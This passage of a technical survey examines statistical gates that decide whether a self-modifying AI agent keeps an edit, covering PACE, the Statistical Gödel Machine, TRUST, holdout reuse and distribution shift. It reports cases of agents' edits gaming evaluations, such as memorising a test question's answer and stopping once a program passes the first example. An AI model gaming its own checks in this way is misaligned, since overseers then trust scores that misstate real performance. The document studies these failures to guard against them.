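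A smaller bet works better for small improvements. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the same 120 wins and 80 losses give evidence of 56, enough for acceptance. But the gate then needs 17 straight wins to accept an obviously better version, while PACE needs eight. The size of the bet can also depend on earlier results without affecting the proof, since the average factor is at most 1 for any bet between 0 and 1. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) includes bets of this kind in a set of statistical tools for self-modifying agents.

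No choice of bet can make up for the shortage of data. The table shows roughly how many tasks a paired test of fixed size needs to detect an improvement 80% of the time, at a 5% error rate, when the two versions disagree on 20% of tasks.

| True gain | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 120 |
| 5 points | 490 |
| 3 points | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 3,100 |

If edits varied as much as in He's simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, only about 6% of them would raise the score by 10 points or more, so a gate with 120 tasks would miss most of the useful edits.

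*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system that revises an agent's stored skills and the rules for using them. A revision must fix the failure that prompted it without making the agent noticeably worse on a small development set. For a shop's customer service, this set had only 10 to 14 tasks, and the scores from two runs with the same memory could differ by about 12 points.

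The gate rejected 18 revisions, and the measured change for each was compatible with zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gate discards noise rather than demonstrated gains. But three of the rejected revisions later showed a clear improvement over the starting memory on 86 held-out tasks. In their main comparison, every memory with a clear improvement had gained at least 9 points, so these three were probably large gains that a dozen tasks were too few to detect.

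Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the development check, although a revision still had to fix its original failure. The check would have rejected two of the three revisions, for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. On the held-out tasks, all three resulting memories scored between 14.5 and 18.0 points higher than the starting memory. Neither of those two revisions can have done as much harm as the check indicated, because the three results lie within 3.5 points of each other.

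A noisy gate can reject helpful revisions and accept harmful ones in the same run. In one run, held-out success rose from 54.1% to 71.5% after two accepted revisions but finished at 63.4%. The 8-point drop is slightly more than two runs of an identical memory usually differ by, so the gate probably accepted a harmful revision.

The accepted revisions also look unusually safe when judged by how many tasks they broke. They broke 4 of the 42 development tasks that the previous memory had always solved, or 9.5%, while rerunning an unchanged memory broke 25.9%. A revision is unlikely to make an agent steadier than no change at all. The low count is another example of the winner's curse, because the gate had used these same tasks to choose which revisions to accept and had already filtered out the runs with many broken tasks.

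A statistical gate can be too slow to use. Sengupta's design includes a sequential test for harness edits, but he left it out of the live runs on real bug reports because it would have taken too long. Those runs covered only 52 tasks, but each attempt at a task involves many model calls and a software test suite.

A system can get more from a limited number of tests by choosing them to suit the edit. *When Should Agents Remember* (2026) describes a gate that treats each change to an agent as a hypothesis with a stated precondition. The system applies the change temporarily and tries it on cases where it should help, cases meant to disprove the hypothesis, and cases that check for regressions. If the gain is large but some tests fail, the system can narrow the precondition and test again.

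Choosing test cases that an edit affects should help when the edit rarely matters. If an instruction about refunds affects one task in 20, a random sample of 100 tasks contains about five that test it, whereas 100 refund tasks would all test it. However, a gain on the chosen cases may not raise J. A 20-point gain on refund tasks adds only one point overall, which a small loss on other tasks would cancel.

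### The same rule in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had a rule like this well before language-model agents. A *policy* is a way of choosing actions, and a company with a working policy may have plenty of logged data but be unwilling to try a new policy on its customers. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for this situation. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

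The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising policy and the other part to calculate a lower confidence bound on its performance. If the bound exceeds the minimum, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the company keeps its current policy. Setting the minimum at the incumbent's performance makes this a strict form of the keep-the-incumbent rule.

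The algorithm evaluates the new policy without running it, by reweighting the logged results. If the old policy chose an action 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 60% of the time, that action's result counts three times. Over a long sequence of actions these weights multiply, so a few logged cases can dominate the estimate and the lower bound may be very low. Harness edits rarely come with the probabilities this method needs, so gates for agents usually run the new version on test tasks.

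How the bound is calculated also affects how many improvements the algorithm misses. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) mentions a version based on Student's t-test, which is less conservative because it assumes that average results are normally distributed, and another that estimates the distribution by resampling the data. The paper's experiments used the algorithm as a competitor with δ set at 0.9 or even 1, which leaves a confidence of 10% or none. With stricter settings, the algorithm would presumably have kept the old policy almost every time.

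The incumbent's performance is usually also an estimate. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces the current driving policy when the lower bound on the new policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. This guards against overestimating the new policy but not against underestimating the incumbent, which would lower the threshold for replacement.

Requiring the new policy's worst plausible performance to beat the incumbent's best plausible performance would cover both, but it is too strict. With enough uncertainty, even the incumbent can fail this test against itself, as *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) points out. That paper instead compares the two policies under the same assumptions about the environment and checks whether the new one is better under all of them. The incumbent always ties with itself in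 this comparison, for the same reason that pairing helps an agent's gate.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also puts the bound on the difference. In a simple form, with D the average difference between the versions over N test cases and s the standard deviation of the individual differences, the gate accepts if

D − 1.645 × s / √N > 0

for an error rate of about 5%. In the earlier example, six wins and no losses on 100 tasks give a lower bound of about +2 points, so the new version passes. Eighteen wins and 12 losses give about −3 points, and the incumbent stays.

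For each method, that paper reports the gain in value, the *mistake rate* (how often the method returns a policy worse than the incumbent) and the *improvement rate* (how often it returns a better one). Reports on agent gates would be easier to judge if they included both rates, because a gate could have a low mistake rate just by rejecting nearly everything.

Thomas and colleagues also ran their algorithm repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect data for the next round. They originally stated that the probability of a wrong acceptance over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

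## Many rounds on the same evaluation set

The tests in the previous section lose their guarantee if the proposer has already learned from the same tasks, as it usually has after the first round. The score can then rise while true performance falls, even if every retest gives the same number.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent got a question about a Lady Gaga remix album wrong, so the proposer stored the question and its correct answer in the agent's memory. When the same question came up again, the agent found the stored answer, its score on that question rose from 0 to 1, and greedy acceptance kept the edit.

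On 100 test questions, however, the average score fell from 54.55% to 48.00%. Scores fell on thirteen questions and rose on none. One of the thirteen was about the debut album of a South Korean boy group. The word "album" made the agent retrieve the Lady Gaga note. With a retrieved note, the agent kept fewer paragraphs of evidence, and it dropped one that it needed.

In a deliberate stress test, the system used the same small set of 20 questions to write edits and to score them. Averaged over five runs, the score on these questions rose by 24.4 points. The score on the test questions was up 5.1 points after the first round, its peak, but by the tenth round it was 2.2 points below where it had started. That final loss could be chance, but the gap of about 27 points between the two changes is hard to explain that way.

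### Versions fixed in advance

Testing many versions on the same tasks is not the problem in itself. Suppose somebody writes down k versions before seeing any results, then runs each on N randomly drawn tasks. For a single version, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score is off by more than ε:

P(|S(v) − J(v)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

The probability that this happens to at least one of the k versions is at most k times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

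ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2N) )

With 500 tasks, 1,000 versions and δ = 5%, ε is √(ln(40,000)/1,000), or about 0.10. So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are within about 10 points of true performance. The limit is about 6 points for a single version and about 13 for a million. The number of versions has little effect because the formula uses only its logarithm.

### Versions that depend on earlier results

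The bound fails once a version depends on the scores of earlier ones. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this by using only scores to attack machine learning contests.

Suppose 1,000 versions answer an evaluation set of 500 yes/no questions at random, and each version gives the same answers on every run. Their scores are close to 50%, and the best is about 57%. If only the versions that scored at least half then vote on each question, the majority is right on about 79% of the questions. This happens because a version that scored above half averages about 51.8% correct, so each of the roughly 500 votes is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

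This combined version's true performance is 50%, because random votes are useless on new questions. Its score is 29 points too high, although the limit for 1,000 fixed versions was 10 points. Combining only 100 random versions still gives a score of about 60%. The inflation grows with √(k/N), far faster than the logarithm in the earlier bound.

Limiting what the proposer learns can reduce the error. Suppose it learns only whether the gate accepted or rejected each version, and its random choices are fixed in advance. Each version then depends only on the earlier decisions. Over 100 rounds there are 2^100 possible histories of decisions, each leading to one final version. Someone could in principle list all these final versions before seeing the evaluation set, so the bound for fixed versions applies with k = 2^100. With 500 tasks, this gives an error of at most 0.27.

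If the gate accepts at most five versions, far fewer histories are possible:

C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,5) ≈ 79 million

The limit drops to about 0.15. A gate that rarely accepts anything therefore has a second benefit, because a long run of rejections gives the proposer little information about the tasks. If the proposer sees every score instead, each round has 501 possible results and the limit rises to 0.79, which is too high to be useful.

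Most proposers for agents see more than this, because they read the logs of failed runs. A log can contain the question, the agent's answer and the output of the test it failed. There are so many possible logs that the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. A proposer with complete logs could write a version that looks up all 500 answers and scores 100%.

Overfitting isn't inevitable in this case, and the logs are the best source of information about real faults. But the counting argument holds only for tasks whose logs the proposer never reads, which is a good reason to use one set for learning and another for the gate, as RSEA normally does.

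### Revealing less about the evaluation set

The surest protection is to use new tasks in every round, but good tasks are scarce. Splitting 500 tasks over 100 rounds leaves five per round, which is too few for PACE because it needs at least eight wins to accept anything.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reuses the tasks but reveals less about them. It publishes only the best score so far and updates it only after a gain larger than a set step η:

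```
if score(new) > best + η:
    best = score(new), rounded to a multiple of η
publish best
```

This stops the voting attack. If the published score is 50% and the step is 10 points, almost certainly none of the 1,000 random versions will score high enough to change it. The attacker sees 50% every time and can't tell which versions to keep.

As above, the proof counts possible histories. The published score can rise at most about 1/η times, so few sequences of published scores are possible. With a well-chosen step, the published best score differs from the true performance of the best version so far by at most an amount of order (log(kN)/N)^(1/3). The number of versions again appears only inside a logarithm, but because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many tasks, compared with four times for versions fixed in advance. With a few dozen tasks, the Ladder's step would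 have to be so large that most real improvements would not change the published score.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that can answer more questions. It uses a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set that only an algorithm can access. For each new version, the algorithm compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a budget, and the holdout set needs replacing once the budget runs out.

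In one simulation the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst who kept reusing an ordinary holdout set got a classifier that appeared to be about 63% accurate. The new method gave the correct estimate of about 50%.

A self-modifying agent could use tasks with visible logs as the training set and the gate's tasks as the holdout set. But the simulation had 10,000 examples in each set, while agents often have a few dozen tasks. With so few tasks, the noise added to hide individual tasks would also hide most improvements.

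### Why Kaggle contests overfit so little

These attacks show what could happen, but ordinary use may be much less harmful. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. During a contest, participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public part of the test data. A private part, used once, determines the final ranking. In most contests, the two scores agreed well, and there was little evidence of substantial overfitting.

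One likely reason is that people submit methods they expect to work, rather than random guesses combined by vote. Successive entries also tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand of them offer fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand unrelated entries would. The same should hold for agents whose versions differ by one edit.

Agents are at greater risk in other respects. Kaggle contestants don't see the correct answers to the public test data, but a proposer that reads logs may see them. Contests also often have thousands of test examples. For 1,000 fixed versions, the earlier formula gives a limit of about 3 points with 5,000 examples and about 36 points with 40 examples.

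Recent results from agents are mixed. Reusing 20 HotpotQA questions led to severe overfitting, and so did RSEA's run that used one set for both learning and selection. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine searched on 500 tasks and kept most of its gain on a related benchmark. The size of the evaluation set seems to matter a great deal, though these systems also differ in many other ways.

### A budget for any false acceptance

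PACE's 5% limit applies to each version separately, so the chance of at least one false acceptance grows as more versions are tested, even with fresh tasks in every round. The Statistical Gödel Machine, from Wu and colleagues, instead limits that chance across the entire run.

The system chooses an error rate α_k for the k-th test before it has any results from that test. The probability of at least one false acceptance is then at most α_1 + α_2 + …, so it is enough to keep this sum, which includes failed tests, below the total budget δ. The tests don't have to be independent, but each one must be valid given everything that happened before it.

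If no false acceptance occurs, every replacement raises true performance. So with probability at least 1 − δ, J never falls during the run. This is close to the original guarantee about S, but it applies to J, the quantity users care about, and has a stated error rate of δ.

One possible schedule is α_k = δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), consecutive terms cancel and the α_k sum to δ. The table shows how strict the tests become when δ is 5% and the gate uses PACE's bet, which multiplies the evidence by 1.5 for each win.

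| Test | Allowed error rate | Evidence needed | Straight wins needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACE, every test | 5% | 20 | 8 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 40th | 0.003% | 32,800 | 26 |

Sengupta builds on this design for an agent that may propose edits indefinitely. An earlier schedule for the Statistical Gödel Machine required the total number of tests in advance, so he uses

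δ_k = δ / (3.39 × k × log²(k+1))

with the natural logarithm. The constant 3.39 makes the infinite sum equal δ. With the more obvious constant of 2, the system would spend about 1.69 times its budget. Sengupta's schedule is stricter than the one in the table from the second test until about the 50th, then becomes more generous. By the 1,000th test it allows about six times the error rate, though both rates are tiny by then.

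Sengupta also proves less than Wu and colleagues. To handle edits that change the tasks the agent meets, his gate subtracts a correction equal to the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, multiplied by a constant for how strongly edits shift the tasks. Nobody knows this constant in practice. The correction also penalises good edits, since a version that earns higher rewards has a different reward distribution. Sengupta leaves open whether the error limit still holds when all these parts are combined.

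### What the strict budget costs

Wu and colleagues measured the harm in simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. In one, a program spent 40 rounds adjusting its settings for numerical integration. A gate that used only eight comparisons per proposal made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, and solved 75.8% of the problems at the end. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false acceptances and solved 77.7%, but used about nine times as many comparisons.

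The budget for the whole run did not contribute to that result. A gate that allowed 5% for each test also made no false acceptances, reached the same 77.7% and used slightly fewer comparisons. When the problems required greater precision, all three gates reached the same final performance, so the extra testing did not improve it.

In a second simulation with noisier evidence, the strict budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. Under either gate, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. When improvements were small, the strict budget let through about 0.3 of them per run, compared with 1.3 when each test had its own 5%.

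A better test would recover only part of this loss. Suppose a new version wins 55% of the comparisons and loses the rest. At the tenth test, the gate has a 4.6% chance of accepting it within 512 comparisons. Wu and colleagues calculate that no valid test with the same error rate and number of comparisons could have more than a 14.6% chance of accepting it.

Another test applied the method to a program that trained an image classifier and proposed lower learning rates. The first change gained 11.7 points on development images and 11.9 on the images reserved for the gate, so the system adopted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.02 on the gate's images, so the system rejected it. On 12,804 images that neither step had used, the first change gained 12.0 points and the second only 0.04, so rejecting the second made almost no difference.

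For both decisions, the gate drew 25,000 images at random from the same pool of about 50,000. Fresh draws keep the test valid for the average over that pool, no matter how often the system uses the pool. But Wu and colleagues point out that repeated feedback may improve performance on the pool without improving it elsewhere. An error budget therefore doesn't solve adaptive reuse unless the tasks are new or the test accounts for the reuse.

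### TRUST's budget for the share of false acceptances

Gao and colleagues propose a looser budget in a gate called TRUST. The budget limits the expected share of accepted versions that are unacceptable, instead of the probability of accepting even one unacceptable version. Statisticians use the same idea when they test thousands of genes and can tolerate a few false discoveries among many real ones.

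TRUST divides its budget q among the rounds. The allowed error rate in each round is that round's share of q multiplied by one more than the number of versions accepted so far. If q is 30% and is divided evenly over 30 rounds, the allowed error rate is 1% in the first test, 2% after one acceptance and 5% after four. Each acceptance therefore makes later tests easier to pass. The Statistical Gödel Machine's tests get harder over time regardless of how many versions it accepts.

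If the system has already accepted R versions, a new false acceptance makes up at most 1/(R+1) of all acceptances in the end. It happens with probability at most α_t, so it adds at most α_t/(R+1) to the expected share of false acceptances. This is the amount used in that round, and the amounts for all rounds add up to at most q.

A language model decides how much of the budget each proposal gets, giving more to promising ones. Its choices can't invalidate the guarantee because it must make them before the test. Gao and colleagues compared this method with an even split in only one setting, where the final score was 44.9% with the language model and 43.8% with the even split, a difference well within the noise.

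TRUST also corrects for reused tasks. If the gate may have used a task before, a new version has to do slightly better on it to provide the same amount of evidence. The correction's strength, β, was 0.01 in the main experiments, which compensates for reuse inflating the difference between two versions by 2 points.

That seems reasonable for simple memorisation. One edit to the agent's memory could store up to three solved cases, and each test drew 40 tasks from a pool of 200, so on average 0.6 of the stored cases would come up again, adding at most 1.5 points. But edits can fit the tasks in subtler ways, and the guarantee holds only if β is large enough. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to find the right value from data. Strengthening the correction by raising β to 0.05 also reduced the average gain in one setting from 11.6 to 2.8 points.

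### How the gates compared in six settings

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other gates on HotpotQA, DROP (questions that require reasoning over a text), and APPS (programming problems). They used two language models on each, which made six settings. They ran each gate for 30 rounds with five random seeds per setting and measured the results on 300 held-out tasks. The table shows the average final gain in percentage points.

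| Setting | Greedy | PACE | Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | TRUST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
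| Average | 23.6 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 24.8 |

Under greedy acceptance, 45.59% of the accepted versions did not improve performance on the held-out tasks, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier level of performance averaged 4.963 points under greedy acceptance and 0.047 points under TRUST.

In one case, greedy acceptance mistakenly accepted an instruction to stop once a program would pass the first example in the problem. The score on 40 tasks rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, with four problems better and two worse, but the score on the 300 held-out tasks fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. Some programs now passed the first example but failed the second.

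Final performance differed much less than these error rates suggest. Greedy acceptance gained more than TRUST in two of the six settings, and its overall average was 1.2 points lower. That difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it could easily be chance. The agent also improved faster at the start under greedy acceptance, which matters if people use it throughout the run.

Its high error rate did less harm than it seems because it also accepted 38% to 60% of the real improvements, while TRUST accepted 11% to 21%. Some of its apparent drops are probably measurement noise, too. If two versions disagree on 12% of the 300 held-out tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. A gate that changes versions often has more chances to show a drop.

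As in ZayxShawn's first experiment with PACE, the starting agents had planted faults, so they could do well after a few large repairs. On HotpotQA, the agent's instructions were to answer with the first title it saw and ignore the rest. An agent without such obvious faults would need many small improvements, which TRUST would be more likely to miss.

The strictest gates accepted almost nothing. One form of the Statistical Gödel Machine made no changes, and the form in the table accepted three versions across its 30 runs. With 40 tasks and the experiment's settings, its test required a new version to lead by about 32 points in the first round and 52 by the thirtieth. A more sensitive test would have accepted more versions under the same budget, so the result partly reflects this test and the small number of tasks.

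PACE is the more informative comparison. It has no budget for the whole run, but only about 1% of its accepted versions failed to improve, a smaller share than with TRUST. TRUST gained about 2.4 points more on average than PACE because of its tolerance for losses, not its budget.

### How tolerated losses add up

TRUST counts an accepted version as unacceptable only if it loses at least ε, which was 0.10 in the main experiments. It therefore guarantees that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted versions lose 10 points or more. A version that loses 9 points doesn't count toward the 30% limit.

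The tolerance makes acceptance much easier. For each task, let D be the new version's score minus the incumbent's, and let Y = (1 + D)/2, so that a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For tasks that the gate hasn't used before, TRUST multiplies its evidence by

1 + η × (Y − u)/u, where u = (1 − ε)/2

It does this for four bet sizes η, from 0.10 to 0.75, and averages the results. With no tolerance, u is 0.5 and a tie changes nothing. With a tolerance of 0.10, u is 0.45, so every tie counts as evidence for the new version.

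In the first round, with an even budget, the evidence must reach 100. Five wins and 35 ties are enough with the tolerance, while without it the new version would need 11 wins. PACE requires eight wins, even though it allows five times the error rate.

Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Tolerance per update | Final gain | Accepted versions with no improvement | Largest drop |
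| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 points | none accepted | 0.0 points |
| 0.05 | 4.9 points | 0% | 0.0 points |
| 0.10 | 11.6 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
| 0.15 | 11.6 points | 58% | 5.3 points |

With no tolerance, TRUST accepted nothing in this setting, where PACE gained 10.2 points. With a tolerance of 0.15, TRUST behaved much like greedy acceptance. The good results at 0.10 therefore depend on a tolerance that could easily have been set too low or too high, and Gao and colleagues have no method for choosing it in advance.

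More tasks would make the tolerance more dangerous. Suppose a new version loses 20 of 400 fresh tasks to the incumbent and ties on the rest. It is clearly worse, but its evidence reaches about 230, and TRUST accepts it in the first round. If it loses 2 of 40 tasks and ties on the rest, its evidence is only about 1.5. The small tests in the experiments protected the agent from this kind of loss, which is probably one reason the drops were so small.

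As with Sports Agent's cleanups, the losses can add up, because each test compares against the current incumbent. Five accepted versions that each lose 9 points would lower true performance by 45 points, though none would count as unacceptable. Gao and colleagues include these losses in their lower bound on the final gain, where each accepted update can subtract up to ε. Sengupta's gate has the same weakness, since it accepts any edit whose corrected lower bound on gain is above a small negative tolerance.

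Medical regulators face this problem when a company keeps updating approved software. As Wu and colleagues note, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied it under the name "bio-creep" and proposed comparing updates with earlier approved versions as well as the latest one. A self-modifying agent could likewise test each new version against the best version it has deployed so far, much as RRSI measures losses from its best score. With a tolerance of 10 points, the gate would then reject the second of the five losing updates above, because the total loss would reach 18 points. Whenever the incumbent was no longer the best version, the gate would have to run a third version, the best one, on every task. It would still have to identify the best version from noisy scores.

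## When deployment tasks differ from evaluation tasks

A gate with perfectly exact scores can still deploy the wrong version if users bring different tasks from the ones in the evaluation set.

Suppose there are two types of task, A and B, and the gate has each version's exact success rate on each type. Type A makes up 70% of the evaluation set but only 40% of the tasks in deployment.

| | Type A | Type B | Evaluation mix | Deployment mix |
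| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | 80% | 60% | 74% | 68% |
| New version | 90% | 50% | 78% | 66% |

The new version scores 10 points higher than the deployed version on type A tasks and 10 points lower on type B tasks, so it is better only if more than half of the tasks in deployment are type A. It scores four points higher overall in the evaluation but two points lower in deployment, where type A tasks are less common.

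### How much of a lead a shift can remove

Let D(t) be the new version's expected reward on task t minus the incumbent's. Let P(t) be the share of task t in the evaluation and Q(t) its share in deployment. The new version's lead is the sum over all tasks of P(t) × D(t) in the evaluation and Q(t) × D(t) in deployment.

The *total variation distance* between the two mixes, TV, is the smallest share of tasks that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. Each changed task replaces one value of D with another, and no replacement can cost more than the difference between the largest and the smallest value. Therefore

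lead in deployment ≥ lead in evaluation − (max D − min D) × TV

In the example, D is +10 points on type A and −10 on type B, so the range is 20 points. Three tasks in ten change from type A to type B, so the lead can fall by at most 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. It falls by exactly that much, from +4 to −2.

With these two types, a 4-point lead survives any change in less than 20% of the tasks. If every task counts as its own type, the bound protects the lead much less. One version may always solve a task that the other never solves, so D can range from −100 to +100 points, and a 4-point lead is safe only if less than 2% of the tasks change. Grouping the tasks narrows the range, but the bound then holds only if the shift changes how common each group is and not the mix of tasks within it.

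If the new version is at least as good as the deployed one on every type of task, no change in the mix of tasks can reverse the decision to adopt it. A gate could test each type separately, but it would need enough tasks of each type, and every extra test gives a good version another chance to fail. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time.

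Builders who know the deployment mix can instead reweight the scores to match it. The new version then gets 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%, which is correct, but scores from actual evaluations become noisier. With 70 type A tasks and 30 type B tasks, reweighting raises the standard deviation of the incumbent's score from 4.3 to 5.7 points, because the 30 type B tasks now determine 60% of the score.

### The order of the versions matters more than their scores

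The keep-the-incumbent rule uses scores only to rank versions. If deployment tasks are harder and every version scores 12 points lower on them, the evaluation scores are too high, but the rule still picks the right version.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how well rankings of image classifiers carry over to new test sets. They built new test sets for two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Then they ran existing models on the new images.

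Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

so a model that led by one point on the old images led by about 1.1 points on the new ones.

The experiment also gives evidence about the reuse problem from the previous section, since researchers had tuned models on the old test images for almost ten years. If this tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues think accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

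These results show that large leads survive a mild shift, but they provide little evidence about small ones. The models scored from 21% to 83% on the old ImageNet images, while a self-modifying system often compares versions that differ by one edit. Among the best models, the first fell to third place and the fourth rose to first. These two had been only 0.4 points apart, and the margin of error on the new set was about one point, so the change in order could be noise.

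There is less evidence about agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each produced a final agent that beat the initial one on benchmarks the search had not used. But those improvements were large, and a higher benchmark average can include tasks on which the initial agent did better.

### Skills that helped one model and hurt another

The language model can also change, since teams often install a newer model under an existing harness. *SkillNEO* tests this by giving two stronger models the same tasks and the skills that its search had selected with GPT-5.4 Mini, unchanged. The table covers the 41 tasks whose skills had changed.

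| Model | Original skills | Evolved skills | Tasks better | Tasks tied | Tasks worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.5% | 67.8% | 29 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 71.1% | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 74.4% | 11 | 23 | 7 |

The evolved skills were better on average for all three models. They did not lose on any individual task with Mini, but they lost on eight tasks with one of the other models and seven with the other.

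Not all of these losses are evidence of harm. GPT-5.5's scores with the original skills come from published results, which may reflect slightly different conditions. On the 45 tasks whose skills had not changed, it scored about 3 points lower in the new runs than in the published ones. Luna ran both sets of skills under the same conditions, but only three times per task. On those same 45 tasks, it did worse on about seven in the second set of runs and better on about as many, so seven losses on 41 tasks could be chance.

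Some of Luna's losses have a clear cause. In two tasks about electricity grids, the revised skills changed the formula for demand. All six of Luna's runs with the revised skills used the new formula and failed the cost check, whereas four of six runs with the original skills had passed. With the same revised skills, Mini improved on one of these tasks and did as well as before on the other.

In another task, Luna had to sort documents into folders. With the revised skills, it always put the new folders inside the source folder, where the checker counted the documents as unsorted. The skills included an instruction to verify its work thoroughly, but none to check that the source folder was empty.

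Luna's results also resemble the example with types A and B. Its average score rose 44.4 points on four cybersecurity tasks and fell 11.9 points on seven industrial tasks. If those differences are real, a user with only industrial work would have been better off with the original skills, even though the overall average rose.

Gains that held up in Mini's final test were the most likely to carry over to Luna. Luna gained an average of 18.3 points on the 29 tasks where Mini had improved and lost an average of 8.3 on the 12 where Mini had tied. Restoring the original skills on those 12 tasks would have raised Luna's average over all 86 tasks from 71.9% to about 73%. This grouping uses the final results, so a rule chosen in advance might do worse. After a change of model, it is safer to rerun the gate with the new model and include the original harness among the candidates.

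### Bounds for drift and mismatch

Tasks can also change gradually while the system runs. Cai and colleagues extend their result about true performance to this case. Let J_k be performance on the tasks of round k, and let η_k be the total variation distance between the tasks of round k and those of the next round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the performance of an unchanged version can move by at most η_k in one round. If each accepted change guarantees a gain of Δ_k, then with probability at least 1 − β,

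J_K(v_K) − J_0(v_0) ≥ (sum of Δ_k over accepted changes) − (sum of η_k over all rounds)

The bound adds a gain only when the gate accepts a change, but it subtracts drift every round. Suppose the gate accepts five changes in 30 rounds, each with a guaranteed gain of 3 points, and 1% of the tasks change per round. The gains total 15 points and the drift totals 30, so the bound allows a net loss of up to 15 points.

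Real losses should usually be much smaller than the bound, which assumes that each changed task turns a certain success into a certain failure. The bound also adds up drift that later reverses. If the mix alternates between 70% and 40% type A, every change adds 30 points to the total, even though the mix returns to where it started after two rounds.

The left side of the inequality compares the final version on today's tasks with the original version on the first round's tasks, so it can fall just because the tasks have become harder. To find out whether self-modification was worthwhile, a team would have to run the original version on today's tasks too.

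A second theorem covers evaluation tasks that differ from deployment tasks within the same round. Let ε be the largest difference between any version's performance on the two, taken over the incumbent and every version that the gate might deploy. In each round, the expected change in deployed performance is at least

(expected guaranteed gain) − 2β − η − 2ε

where β is now the error rate for that round. The error rate counts double because a wrong acceptance can turn a supposed gain of up to 1 into a loss of up to 1. The mismatch also counts double, once for the old version and once for the new one.

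This bound can be very loose. In the opening example, scores are exact and nothing drifts, so β and η are zero. The incumbent's performance differs by 6 points between the two mixes and the new version's by 12, so ε is 12 points. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the change is at least 4 − 24 = −20 points, while the true change is −2. The bound would also be −20 if both versions had lost 12 points, even though the new version would have kept its 4-point lead. The earlier bound avoids this problem because it uses the differences between the versions rather than the change in each version's score.

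Both bounds require an estimate of how much two task mixes differ. Cai and colleagues propose defining task types in advance and comparing how often each type occurs in samples from the two mixes. This works only if a version does about equally well on all tasks within a type. If all refunds were one type, for example, the comparison would miss a shift from simple refunds to disputed ones.

### Replacing the evaluation set

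Teams replace an evaluation set when it becomes too easy, its answers leak, or the work changes. Scores on the old and new sets are then not comparable, even if both contain the same kind of task.

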